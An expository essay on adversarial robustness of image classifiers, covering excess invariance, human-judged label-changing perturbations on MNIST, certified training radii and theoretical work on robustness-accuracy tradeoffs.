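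A likely explanation is that an attack can search through countless patterns that mean nothing to people, and it needs only one that the network handles badly. The label-changing images contain a faint pen stroke that wasn't designed to exploit any such weakness. A network that has learned to discount marks of brightness 0.2 will probably discount one of 0.3 too.

The series is the study's best evidence that robust training itself makes a network miss changes of label, because it removes most of the other differences between the models, though it relies on the same few dozen images. It also shows that choosing a smaller radius doesn't fully solve the problem. A smaller ball contains fewer label-changing images, but training on it can still make a network less responsive to changes outside it.

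### Internal features and final answers

One finding from the same period seems to point the other way. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Logan Engstrom and colleagues (2019) looked for pairs of images that have different true labels but produce nearly the same values inside the network. According to Tramèr and colleagues, such pairs are hard to find for robust models, whereas the 2018 experiments with a network that can be run backwards had shown that they are common for ordinary ones. By this measure, robust training makes a network less invariant.

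Tramèr and colleagues reply that the two findings concern different layers. Engstrom and colleagues compared the values from which the network makes its decision, while the tests on altered digits measure the decision itself, which depends only on the highest score. Suppose a network is shown a 3 and gives "3" a score of 9 and "5" a score of 1. Someone alters the image until people read it as a 5, and the scores become 6 and 5. The scores have changed too much for this to be the kind of pair that Engstrom and colleagues were looking for, but "3" still has the highest score, so the network has made an invariance error. The altered digits also have to stay within a small ball, and the feature comparison has no such limit.

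The reply removes the contradiction, but it doesn't follow that the new stroke always changes the values in a robust model's inner layers. In the rounding classifier, the altered image and the original produce identical values at every layer, so a highly robust model can be invariant in both senses. The published agreement rates cover only final answers, so they can't be used to tell which case applies to L-infinity PGD. Comparing its scores before and after each alteration would settle the question without additional human labels.

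### A certificate that holds while the label changes

Most of a certified model's result is predictable in advance. Zhang and colleagues report verified errors between 12.06% and 12.74% for three versions of their large MNIST network, all trained and verified at a radius of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues used a pre-trained model certified on 87% of test digits.

The team ran this model on all 100 of the algorithm's images at 0.4, including those that people still read as the original digit. The model returned the original label on 96% of them and agreed with people on 63%. On the 50 images made by hand, it agreed with people on 12%, which is about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. (The paper's introduction gives 60% instead of 63% for the algorithm's images.)

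These agreement rates depend almost entirely on how often people changed their answer. If people gave a new label to a share q of the images, a model that always returns the original label agrees with them on the remaining 1 − q.

| Images at 0.4 | New label from people (q) | 1 − q | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 37% | 63% | 63% |
| By hand | 88% | 12% | 12% |

Both predictions match to the percentage point. The model did depart from the original label on four of the algorithm's images. For the total to remain at 63, those departures must have gained as many agreements as they lost, so the model can have returned the new digit on at most two of the 37 relabelled images. If the introduction's 60% is correct, it returned the new digit on none of them.

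The 12% therefore mainly measures how many digits a person can turn into other digits within the ball. The experiment reveals little about this network, because any classifier with a similar certificate would score about the same on these images.

The proof is correct, and the model behaved as the proof requires. The 87% is the share of test digits around which the model's answer is constant, and it should not be read as the share the model gets right throughout the ball. If 88% of test digits have a label-changing neighbour within 0.4, then at least 75% (88 + 87 − 100) have both such a neighbour and a constant answer, so the model must get the neighbour wrong. Judged by human labels, its accuracy on the worst image in each ball is therefore at most 25%. The 88% comes from only 50 images, but even at the bottom of its 95% interval, 76%, the limit rises only to 37%, which is still far below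 87%.

### Large radii in current work

Work on certified training still uses MNIST at a radius of 0.3. The benchmark *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024; International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) tuned six certified training methods at radii of 0.1 and 0.3 and certified up to 93.95% of test digits at 0.3. In 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* reached 94.00% with plain interval bound propagation, the simplest method in its comparison. It concludes that methods have probably hit a performance barrier on this benchmark and advises caution about small reported gains. Both papers compare their results with earlier ones at the same radii. This is a fair reason to keep the radii for ranking training methods, but it is unrelated to whether the digits keep their labels. Neither paper reports results at 0.4.

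Some recent verification work uses smaller balls. *Veriphi* (2026) tests MNIST networks at radii from 0.01 to 0.1. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses 0.15, 0.2 and 0.25, and its strongest verifiers can certify 84% of digits at the smallest of these radii and 22% at the largest. The 2020 human study covered only 0.3 and 0.4, so it didn't measure how often labels change within these smaller balls.

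The radius in a results table can also be smaller than the one used in training. Zhang and colleagues reported results at 0.3 for networks trained at 0.4, and Mao and colleagues trained at 0.2 for their tests at 0.1. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) includes results at 0.2 for networks trained at 0.3. Training on a larger ball often makes the smaller one easier to certify. But if excess invariance extends beyond the training radius, as the 2020 series suggests, a network certified at only 0.1 or 0.2 may still be insensitive to pen strokes that people can see.

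The wording of certificates hasn't changed much either. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) define a certificate as a guarantee that the prediction stays the same within the ball. They say it signals that the prediction "can be trusted with respect to the specified threat model", and they assume that the attacker's change is imperceptible. That assumption is safe in their main ImageNet comparison, where the L2 radius of 0.14 is too small to allow a change of 0.15 to even one colour value in one pixel. It fails for MNIST at 0.3, where people can see the new strokes and sometimes read a different digit.

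The arithmetic used for the 2019 model also gives a ceiling on the accuracy of current models, without any new experiment. At 0.3, between 14% and 26% of attempts produced a label-changing image, depending on the method and the counting rule. A model with a certificate for 94% of test digits must therefore be wrong somewhere in the ball for at least 8% to 20% of all test digits, so its accuracy on the worst image, as people would judge it, is at most 80% to 92%. This correction is much smaller than the one at 0.4, but it would grow if better searches found more label-changing images.

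Mao and colleagues counted how many of the six certified models obtained a certificate for each of the 10,000 test digits. At 0.3, all six certified 9,180 digits and all six failed on 452. If the models had failed independently, the expected counts would have been 6,816 and 0. Mao and colleagues infer that some digits are intrinsically harder to certify. A model *should* fail to get a certificate for a digit with a label-changing neighbour, but the counts indicate that all six models certify some of these digits. Even at the strict rate of 14%, about 1,400 test digits have such a neighbour, while only 820 lack a certificate from at least one model. That leaves at least 580 digits for which all six models have a proof of constancy over a ball that contains a different digit. This estimate is rough because the 14% comes from only 100 images, and at the bottom of its 95% interval the number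 falls to about 30.

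## When one radius cannot serve both demands

Shrinking a ball can exclude images of a different digit, but Tramèr and colleagues argue that no single radius works. A ball small enough to exclude every change that alters the label also excludes many changes that a good classifier should ignore.

### The distance to another class

Their argument uses a distance that depends on the image and the oracle but not on any model. For a test image x with true label y, they define

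$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\,\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\,\}$$

This class-changing distance is the size of the smallest change that turns x into a valid member of another class. Changes that only make x illegible don't count. The distance also depends on the norm, so the same image of a 3 has different class-changing distances in L-infinity and L0.

Nobody can compute ε\*(x) for a handwritten digit, since that would take human labels for every image near it. But each successful alteration gives an upper bound on ε\*(x) for its test image. For every MNIST image, ε\*(x) is also at most 0.55, as long as people can read a digit drawn at a brightness of 0.55 on a background of 0.45. If every pixel can move by 0.55, a white pixel can fall to 0.45 and a black one can rise to 0.55, which is enough to replace any digit with any other at that contrast.

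Now fix a radius ε, and take a model that labels x correctly and gives the same answer throughout the ball around it.

Suppose ε is at least ε\*(x). The ball then contains an image x₂ with a different valid label. The model still answers y for x₂, so it makes an invariance error. Nothing about the model's architecture or training matters here. (Tramèr and colleagues put the case ε = ε\*(x) on the safe side, but their ball includes its own surface, where x₂ lies.)

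Suppose instead that ε is smaller than ε\*(x). A constant answer on the ball then does no harm, because every legible image in the ball has the label y. We also assume that some image x₁ with the label y lies farther from x than x₂ does. Such images are easy to find. For example, an 8 shifted two pixels to the right is still an 8, but the shift turns some white pixels black, so the L-infinity distance between the two images is close to 1. Since x₁ lies outside the ball, a model that is constant on the ball may still get x₁ wrong, which would be a sensitivity error.

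An error is certain above ε\*(x) but only possible below it. Ordinary networks label many shifted digits correctly, although no norm-ball constraint requires them to. Low robust error at one radius therefore can't guarantee that a model avoids both kinds of error, but the argument doesn't show that every model must make one of them.

### An example in the plane

A simpler example uses points in a plane instead of images, with the vertical axis as the true boundary. Points to the right of the axis are 3s, and points to the left are 5s. The points P = (0.2, 0) and Q = (2, 0) are both 3s. With Euclidean distance, ε\*(P) = 0.2 and ε\*(Q) = 2.

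At a radius of 1, the ball around Q contains only 3s, but the ball around P crosses the axis, and 37% of its area belongs to the 5s. A model that labels all of P's ball 3 is wrong on that 37%. At a radius of 0.1, both balls contain only 3s, but the model can still switch to 5 at (1.8, 0), which is 0.2 from Q and well inside the region of 3s. Any radius from 0.2 up to 2 forces errors near P and still leaves some of the 3s around Q unprotected.

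Giving each point its own radius, just under 0.2 for P and just under 2 for Q, removes the forced errors, but P's ball is still too small vertically. Moving straight up from P never leads to a 5, yet the ball covers only the first 0.2 of that path. The region around P should be narrow towards the axis and long parallel to it, which a ball can't be.

A classifier whose decision boundary is the axis labels every point in this plane correctly. At a radius of 1, standard robust accuracy still counts P as a failure.

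### The share of inputs no model can satisfy

The size of the conflict depends on how many test inputs resemble P. Let s be the share whose class-changing distance is no larger than the radius:

$$s(\varepsilon)=\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\varepsilon^*(x)\le\varepsilon\,\right]$$

For any x in this share, the ball contains an x₂ with a different true label, so a model that is constant on the ball can't also be right throughout it. For every model f, therefore,

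$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,f \text{ is constant on the ball around } x \text{ and right throughout it}\,\right]\le 1-s(\varepsilon)$$

Here "right" means agreeing with the oracle wherever the oracle gives a class. If half of the test points in the plane lie at P and half at Q, then s(1) = 0.5, and no model can meet both demands on more than half of the test points.

If people could label every possible image, the oracle would reach this limit, but illegible images can make the limit unattainable. At an L-infinity radius of 0.5, the ball around every MNIST image contains the same uniform grey square. This square adds nothing to s, but a model can give it only one label. The model can therefore be correct on a test image and constant throughout its ball only for images of one digit.

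Increasing the radius can raise s but never lower it, and human labels give lower bounds on s for MNIST. At an L-infinity radius of 0.4, people saw a different digit in 88% of the hand-made images, so a model could be both constant across the ball and correct for at most 12% of that sample, or 6 of 50 digits. At a radius of 0.3, people saw a different digit in 26% of the hand-made images, so the limit is 74%.

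The standard objective can favour the less accurate of two classifiers. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, give an example with two equally likely inputs that are less than ε apart and have different labels. A classifier that labels both correctly has a robust error of 100%, because each input lies in the other's ball. One that always gives the same answer has a robust error of 50%, the lowest possible. Minimising robust error would therefore reduce accuracy from 100% to 50%. Real MNIST digits of different classes are much farther apart than the two inputs in this example, so a model can be constant around nearly all of them without misclassifying any test images.

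### What the bound leaves open

The uniform-radius objective is incompatible with the true labels, but a model that always agreed with the oracle would still make neither kind of error.

*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) describes three measures of robustness. Prediction-change robustness is the distance to the nearest input where the model's answer changes. Corrupted-instance robustness is the distance to the nearest input where the answer differs from the *original* true label. Error-region robustness is the distance to the nearest input where the answer differs from that input's *own* true label. If every image had a label, a model equal to the oracle would score ε\*(x) on the first two measures, since its answer changes exactly where the true label does. Its error-region robustness would be infinite, because it is never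 wrong. The usual robust accuracy is a corrupted-instance measure, so it penalises this perfect model wherever ε\*(x) is at most ε.

Below the smallest ε\*(x) in the data, even that penalty disappears, and a single model can have neither robust error nor invariance errors. The argument therefore can't fully explain the experiments, in which networks trained at L-infinity radii below 0.1 already missed more new digits than the undefended network did. Presumably few MNIST digits, if any, can change class within 0.1, so the bound allows an almost perfect model at those radii, and the cause must be in how these networks learn.

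### Whether a better distance would help

The trouble in the plane came partly from measuring distance in a way that ignores the labels. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with the oracle if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image outside it:

$$\mathcal{O}(x_1)=\mathcal{O}(x)\neq\mathcal{O}(x_2)\ \Longrightarrow\ \mathrm{dist}(x,x_1)<\mathrm{dist}(x,x_2)$$

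A distance that breaks this rule even once is misaligned. Their Lemma 4 states that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with the oracle.

To prove it, suppose someone has an aligned distance. They store one labelled example of each digit and give any new image the label of the closest example. If the new image is a 7, alignment guarantees that it is closer to the stored 7 than to any other stored example, so it is labelled 7. Ten labelled images and the distance are therefore enough to classify every legible digit. The published proof uses limits of sequences, but the result follows directly from the definition. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier can construct an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and to 1 otherwise.

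The lemma is correct, but the definition of alignment is too strict to be of much use for comparing distances. When a 3 fades gradually into an 8, the oracle's label must change from 3 at some point b. Arbitrarily close to b are an image p that the oracle labels 3 and an image q that it doesn't. As p and q approach b, any continuous distance between them shrinks to zero, while the distance from p to a 3 in someone else's handwriting does not. Eventually q is closer to p than that other 3 is, so alignment fails.

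The same reasoning applies to every norm and to every distance that a neural network computes continuously from two images. It doesn't apply to the 0-or-1 distance in the proof, but only because that distance is discontinuous. The continuous measures are therefore all misaligned, whether they track human perception closely or barely at all. One could compare them by drawing many random triples, each with two images from one class and one from another, and counting how often each measure puts the images of the same class closer together. Tramèr and colleagues don't propose a graded score of this kind.

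Muthukumar and colleagues point out another problem with learned perceptual distances. The neural networks used to compute them are themselves vulnerable to adversarial attacks, so an attacker may find a visible change for which the computed distance is small.

A useful robustness region must exclude changes that alter the label and include as many harmless changes as possible, but it doesn't need a perfectly aligned distance. Researchers have proposed several theories to define such regions, and two of the main ones differ on where the true label of an altered image comes from.

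### Counting only changes that keep the label

Two years before the International Conference on Machine Learning paper, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues traced the apparent conflict to the definition of an adversarial change in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018). Their definition uses a base classifier g, which for images is human vision. A change within the ball counts against a model f only if f and g agree on the original image and the change alters f's label but not g's. In the plane, this definition cuts P's ball off at the axis, so a model that switches labels there makes no error.

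Suggala and colleagues train for the sum of the ordinary error R(f) and λ times the adversarial risk, which is the share of inputs that an attacker can alter in this way. Their main theorem assumes that g is Bayes optimal, meaning that it gives the most probable label for every input in the data, and that training can choose any measurable function. Under these assumptions, every minimiser of the sum is also Bayes optimal, whatever the value of λ. When R(f) is a plain count of errors, this follows because g has the lowest possible ordinary error and no adversarial risk, so any function that matches its total must also have the lowest possible ordinary error. They extend the result to the logistic loss, a smooth substitute that training can minimise, if the probability of each label stays at least a fixed amount away from one half.

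They also showed that the old definition causes no loss of accuracy if some Bayes optimal rule has a margin, meaning that it gives the same answer everywhere within ε of almost every input. If no such rule exists, minimisers stop being Bayes optimal once λ is large enough. They illustrated this with points spread evenly over two squares of side 2, whose nearest edges lie one unit to either side of the vertical axis. In each square, 70% of the points have one label and 30% the other, so no classifier can have an error below 30%. Linear classifiers fitted to 100,000 samples had an error of 30% for L-infinity radii up to 1, the margin of the best rule. At larger radii, the error could rise above 30% when λ was large.

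The new definition requires the base classifier's label for every image an attacker might make. For MNIST, that means human labels for images that don't exist yet. Suggala and colleagues suggest querying the base classifier directly, or replacing it with a network trained on a lot of related data. If the substitute is imperfect, the two parts of the objective again favor different classifiers, and λ controls the tradeoff between them.

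The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a model will change its answer when it should. The definition stops penalising correct changes, but it doesn't penalise a model for failing to make them. The earlier classifier that is constant in patches gives every image in the ball around a real digit that digit's label. If balls of different digits don't overlap, this classifier has no ordinary error and no adversarial risk, so it minimises the objective just as the oracle does. Yet it is wrong about every 5 made by altering a real 3 within the ball. Bayes optimality doesn't prevent these errors, because it concerns only inputs that occur in the data.

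Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, close this gap by adding a loss for over-robust examples, where the reference classifier's prediction changes but the model's doesn't. They prove a similar no-tradeoff theorem for classifying a new node in a graph. Their approach still requires a reference classifier.

### Regions drawn from the data

Other theorists derive the regions from the data distribution, so they don't need an oracle. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) starts with the same difficulty as P and Q. A radius large enough to protect a point far from the other class makes the balls around points closer to that class overlap.

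Their ideal classifier gives every input that can occur in the data its most probable label. Any other input gets the label of the nearest one that can occur. Around each data point x, they then define the region

$$V_x=\{\,x' : \rho(x,x')<\rho(x',\text{other class})\,\}$$

where ρ is the chosen distance. The region contains every input that is closer to x than to any data point of the other class. (Points whose two labels are equally likely count as part of the other class.) Suppose the data consist of a negative point at 0 on a line and positive points at 1 and 9. The region for 1 is everything above 0.5, and the region for 9 is everything above 4.5. A single radius would have to stay at 0.5 or less for all three points.

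Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that the ideal classifier is constant and correct over these regions for as large a share of the data as the Bayes optimal classifier labels correctly. No classifier can keep that accuracy with strictly larger regions around every point, but some regions can grow if others shrink. For example, moving the boundary from 0.5 to 0.3 enlarges the region around the positive point at 1 and shrinks the region around the negative point at 0.

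They also show that simple methods can learn this classifier from enough data. The k-nearest-neighbours method gives an input the majority label of its k closest training examples. For ordinary accuracy, k has to grow without limit as the number of examples n grows, but more slowly than n. For robustness over slightly shrunken versions of the regions, k must also grow faster than the logarithm of n, because the method has to be right across whole regions, not just at typical points. The theorem covers any data distribution, but only as n tends to infinity, so it gives no sample size for a particular task. Practitioners also can't check the result on real images. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri note that the regions are "not computable in practice", because they depend on knowing exactly which inputs can occur.

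Chowdhury and Urner arrived independently at nearly the same ideal classifier. They define the margin rate Φ(r) as the share of inputs that lie within r of a point where this classifier gives a different answer. It plays the same role as s(r), with the ideal classifier in place of the human oracle. If Φ(r) is at most η, two guarantees follow:

- The ideal classifier's robust error at radius r is within η of the lowest possible.
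- Any classifier with the lowest robust error has an ordinary error within η of the lowest possible.

If each input also has only one possible label, the two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction η of the inputs. This gives a principled way to choose a single radius r, but for some well-separated distributions, any radius above the largest permitted one makes the two optimal classifiers disagree on half of the inputs. Choosing r this way also requires the margin rate, which depends on the unknown distribution.

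Even a radius that passes this test can leave some points less robust than they could be. Chowdhury and Urner place two points at (−1, 0.9) and (−1, 1.1) and two more at (1, 0.9) and (1, 2), with the upper point of each pair in one class and the lower point in the other. The left pair limits a common radius to 0.1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 achieves that radius, but it lies only 0.1 from (1, 0.9) when the right pair has room for a margin of 0.55.

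They therefore propose a loss that requires a model to be constant on the largest ball where the ideal classifier is constant. Since nobody knows the ideal classifier, they estimate the radius as a fraction c of the distance to the nearest training example with a different label. With c at most one half, balls of different classes can't overlap. In the example, c = ½ gives radii of 0.1 on the left and 0.55 on the right.

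If each input has only one possible label, the simplest nearest-neighbour method can be trained on random points from these balls and its error will still fall below any chosen level, given enough data. *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2022), the conference version, keeps this result. But the number of examples that the 2021 proof requires grows at least as fast as (3√d/r)^d, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the largest radius with an acceptable margin rate. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and a Euclidean radius of 3, that is more than 10^1,100 images, so the proof gives no assurance at realistic sample sizes. The bound is very loose, since nearest-neighbour methods do well on MNIST with 60,000 images.

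### Why data-based regions miss the altered digits

For label-changing digits, the bigger problem is how Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's ideal classifier labels images outside the data. If a crisp 8 is blended towards a 3 at an L-infinity radius of 0.3, until people read a 3, the altered image is 0.3 from the original. Any crisp image of another digit differs from the original by nearly 1 at some pixel, so it is at least about 0.7 from the altered image. The altered image is therefore much closer to the original 8 than to any real 3. If MNIST never contains such faint strokes, the ideal classifier labels the altered image 8, and their region around the original 8 includes it.

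The data-based radius of Chowdhury and Urner has the same weakness. With c = ½ and nearly black-and-white digits, it is close to 0.5 in L-infinity. That is larger than both the usual 0.3 and the 0.4 at which most of the hand-made images changed class. A smaller c would give smaller balls, but there is no way in their theory to find the value of c at which people start to see another digit.

The theorems remain true, because they concern accuracy on the data and no data lie near these altered images. The theorists give each image the label of its nearest data point, but people label these images differently. Data-based regions help when two classes come close together within the data. If people see a different class where the dataset has no examples, only their answers, or a good substitute for them, can show where the boundary is.

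### Theory since 2025

Muthukumar and colleagues replace the ball with a region that depends on both position and direction. They call a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label. Their projected displacement threat measures how far a change δ goes along each unsafe direction u, divided by the distance g\*(x, u) at which the label changes in that direction, and takes the largest result:

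$$d^*(x,\delta)=\sup_{u\ \text{unsafe}}\ \frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,0)}{g^*(x,u)}$$

Every change that crosses the boundary has a threat of at least 1, so a threshold just below 1 excludes them all. From P in the plane, a move straight to the right has a threat of 0 at any length, which clearly improves on the ball. A move straight up reaches a threat of 1 after 0.4, because it has a component along diagonal directions that cross the axis. The new region reaches twice as far upwards as P's ball of radius 0.2, but it still leaves out most of the upward path, on which the label never changes.

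Computing the exact threat requires knowing the true boundary between the classes. The practical version estimates unsafe directions from training images of other classes. Those images lie well past the point where people would change their answer, so the location of that point must be inferred.

Certification can also vary by input. In randomised smoothing, a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. More noise allows certificates at larger radii but lowers accuracy at small ones. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the certificate stays valid when the noise level differs between inputs, provided it is constant around each one. They train a second model to predict the best level for each image. But they choose the noise to improve certified accuracy, which assumes that the original label is correct throughout the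 certified region, so the method does not limit the certified radius to ε\*(x).

A more direct response is to redefine robustness. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* attributes the tradeoff to a definition of robust error that demands local invariance. It proposes local equivariance instead, meaning that a model's output should change as the true output changes. Like Suggala's definition, this requires some knowledge of the true output for the altered image.

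The number of training examples is probably not the main obstacle in principle. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) uses the standard theory of how many examples a learner needs to come close to the best classifier in a given class. It proves that, for problems with two labels, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning in the worst case, up to a constant factor. The result holds for any rule that assigns each input a set of allowed changes, even if the sets differ in size and shape, so it covers the ideal case in which each image's set contains exactly the changes that preserve its label. But the learner has to know the rule in advance, and writing down the ideal rule for handwritten digits would require already knowing where people stop seeing one digit and start seeing another.

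## Why a model robust past the label change can still score well

The model certified at a radius of 0.4 gives the same answer for every image within that radius of 87% of test digits. Near most of those digits there is an image that people would label differently, so the model gets it wrong. These errors don't hurt its test scores. Tramèr and colleagues ask whether an over-robust model can fit its training data at all and, if it can, why it also does well on digits it has never seen.

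A model robust past the label change can still score well if the data meets two conditions. Training images from different classes must be far enough apart that the norm balls around them don't overlap. The data must also contain a feature (any quantity computed from the image) that predicts the label and withstands large changes to the image.

### The gap between the classes

If the balls around two images with different labels share a point, a classifier can give that point only one label, so it can't be right throughout both balls. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, derived a lower bound on robust error from this observation. With two classes, they pair off as many images with different labels and overlapping balls as possible, and every classifier must fail on at least one image in each pair. Under the L-infinity norm,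 two balls of radius ε overlap whenever their centres are at most 2ε apart, because the average of the two images then lies in both. Tramèr and colleagues require only that the images be more than ε apart, which is necessary but not sufficient to keep the balls from overlapping.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label, then repeated the measurement with randomly assigned labels.

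| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack radius used for comparison | 0.1 | 0.031 |
| Closest pair, training to training | 0.737 | 0.212 |
| Closest pair, test to training | 0.812 | 0.220 |
| Average distance, training to training | 0.990 | 0.479 |
| Closest training pair, random labels | 0.231 | 0.125 |
| Average training distance, random labels | 0.902 | 0.476 |

The gap between MNIST classes is seven times the radius of 0.1, but the human study used radii of 0.3 and 0.4. At 0.3, two balls overlap if their centres are within 0.6 of each other, and no two training digits of different classes are that close. At 0.4 the limit is 0.8, and at least one pair overlaps. No two MNIST images are more than 1 apart, and the average distance from a training digit to its nearest neighbour of another class is 0.990, so at most about 5% of training digits can have such a neighbour within 0.8. On CIFAR-10,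 at the usual radius of 8/255, balls overlap only if their centres are within 0.063, which is far less than the distance between the closest images of different classes.

A gap this large allows a perfect robust score on the training set. A training 8 altered by up to 0.3 is still at least 0.437 from every training digit of another class, so a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training digit labels every image in the ball an 8. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both accurate and robust at radius r.

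They conclude that the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy is not intrinsic to image classification. That follows if the original label is correct throughout each ball. But at a radius of 0.3, some balls contain images that people read as another digit, and the classifier in the proof misclassifies them. The theorem therefore also shows that an over-robust classifier can fit its training data perfectly.

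Ordinary networks can do this too, at least at small radii. When Yang and colleagues trained standard architectures on the test images as well as the training images, accuracy under attack reached 99.98% on MNIST at radius 0.1 and 99.99% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.031. They included the test images only to show that such networks exist.

### What lies in the gap

As the left-hand strokes of an 8 fade to leave a 3, people change their answer at some point, but MNIST has no images of the intermediate stages. Its digits are centred, straightened and almost entirely black and white. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large version of MNIST might not contain their altered digits.

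The gap between classes in the dataset therefore depends on which images it contains, but the point at which people see a different digit depends on how much contrast they need to make out a stroke. A perturbation of 0.4 is usually enough to reach that point, although the nearest real digit of another class is typically 0.99 away.

The width of the gap is also a poor guide to how different two digits look. With random labels, the average distance on MNIST drops only from 0.990 to 0.902, and on CIFAR-10 it barely changes. Most images are far from every other image, including those of their own class, because two images are at distance 1 if a single pixel is black in one and white in the other. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) makes the related criticism that separation only rules out other classes within a given radius, so an image can meet the condition and still lie closer to another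 class than to its own. Yang and colleagues also measured only L-infinity distances, so their numbers can't be used to explain why models fit the training data while ignoring changes to 25 pixels. That would require counting how many pixels differ between the closest digits.

Separation explains how a model can fit its training data, but it doesn't explain success on new images. The CIFAR-10 classes are well separated, yet in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, an adversarially trained network resisted attack on about 93% of training images and only 43.5% of test images. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, their smaller network resisted attack on 99.9% of training images and 97.2% of test images. Something about the digits allows robustness to carry over from training images to new ones.

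### A model with an overly robust feature

Tramèr and colleagues infer from the certified model that MNIST must contain features that predict the label and are too robust. This is true almost by definition if any quantity computed from the image counts as a feature, because the certified model's own output is such a quantity. More interestingly, they argue that these features come from collecting and cleaning the dataset, which strengthens patterns that have little to do with the true label, some of which happen to be very hard to disturb.

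They illustrate this with an artificial task. A fair coin toss z, equal to +1 or −1, decides the true class of each input. The input itself is a list of d + 2 numbers:

$$x_1=\frac{z}{2},\qquad x_2=\begin{cases}+z & \text{with probability } \frac{1+1/k}{2}\\[2pt] -z & \text{with probability } \frac{1-1/k}{2}\end{cases},\qquad x_3,\dots,x_{d+2}\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt d},\,k\right)$$

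The last d numbers are weak features, drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance k whose mean is shifted very slightly towards the true class. The oracle's label is the sign of the first number, 𝒪(x) = sign(x₁). Since x₁ is always +½ or −½, no L-infinity change smaller than 0.5 can alter the true label.

The larger the constant k, the less informative the other features are. In the wider world k is large, say 100, so x₂ matches the true class 50.5% of the time, and all the weak features added together match it 54% of the time. Cleaning the data lowers k to 1 + α, where α is small. With α = 0.1, x₂ matches the true class 95.5% of the time and the pooled weak features 83%. The people who label the dataset make a few mistakes, so the recorded label y differs from the oracle's with probability δ. Models are trained on the cleaned data and tested on data from the same source.

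Now consider the classifier f(x) = sign(x₂), which ignores the only number that matters. Lemma 7 in the paper makes two statements about it.

The first is that its accuracy stays above 1 − α/2 even when an attacker can change every number by up to 0.99. Since x₂ is +1 or −1, a change of 0.99 can't reverse its sign, so the attacker achieves nothing and the robust accuracy equals the ordinary accuracy. The chance that x₂ matches the true class is

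$$\frac{1+\frac{1}{1+\alpha}}{2}=1-\frac{\alpha}{2(1+\alpha)}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\alpha}{2}$$

With α = 0.1 this is 95.5%, just above the promised 95%. But the proof contains a small slip, because it treats the true class and the recorded label as the same thing. If 1% of the recorded labels are wrong, the classifier's accuracy on them is

$$0.99\times 0.9545+0.01\times 0.0455\approx 0.945$$

which is below 95%. The stated bound holds only if δ is at most α²/2, or 0.5% in this example. Nothing important depends on the missing half point.

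Second, under changes of this size, the classifier agrees with the oracle 0% of the time. Take an input with x₁ = ½ and x₂ = 1, which the classifier gets right. An attacker lowers only x₁, by 0.6, to −0.1. The true class is now −1, but the classifier still outputs +1, which is an invariance error. If x₂ already disagrees with the true class, the classifier is wrong without any change to the input. So every input has a point within 0.99 of it where the classifier is wrong.

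For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the two simplest classifiers compare as follows:

| Classifier | Test accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Robust accuracy at 0.99 | Agreement with the oracle at 0.99, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign(x₁), the oracle's rule | 99% | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| sign(x₂) | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% | 0% |

At a radius of 0.99, the standard score is much higher for the classifier that uses the wrong feature, and a test set can't reveal the mistake because it went through the same cleaning. On uncleaned data with k = 100, the accuracy of sign(x₂) would fall to about 50%.

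The weak features also show that separation between inputs alone explains little here. With d = 10,000, two inputs typically differ by more than 5 in at least one weak feature, whatever their classes. The balls of radius 0.99 around a modest number of training inputs would rarely overlap. A model could therefore memorise any labels, but it generalises only because x₂ predicts the label.

### The weak features and Lemma 6

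The model includes weak features to explain ordinary adversarial examples. According to Lemma 6, the Bayes optimal classifier for the cleaned data agrees with the oracle at least 1 − δ of the time, but an attacker who changes each number by order 1/√d can reduce this agreement to zero.

The argument works for a classifier that puts substantial weight on the weak features. Let S be their sum divided by √d. With α = 0.1, S has mean z and variance 1.1. In the classifier sign(4x₁ + S), the term 4x₁ equals 2z, so for an input of class +1 the total averages 3, with a standard deviation of about 1.05, and the classifier is right 99.8% of the time. With d = 10,000, an attacker who lowers every weak feature by 0.1 lowers S by 0.1 × 10,000/100 = 10. The total then averages −7, and the classifier is almost always wrong. This change is a fifth of the change needed to alter the true class, and an even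 smaller one is enough as d grows.

As stated, however, the lemma is false. The recorded label depends on the input only through x₁, so once x₁ is known, the weak features add no information about y. The Bayes optimal classifier is sign(x₁). It always agrees with the oracle, and the attack on the weak features doesn't affect it. The published proof assumes that this classifier gives the weak features enough weight to matter, but their best weight is zero.

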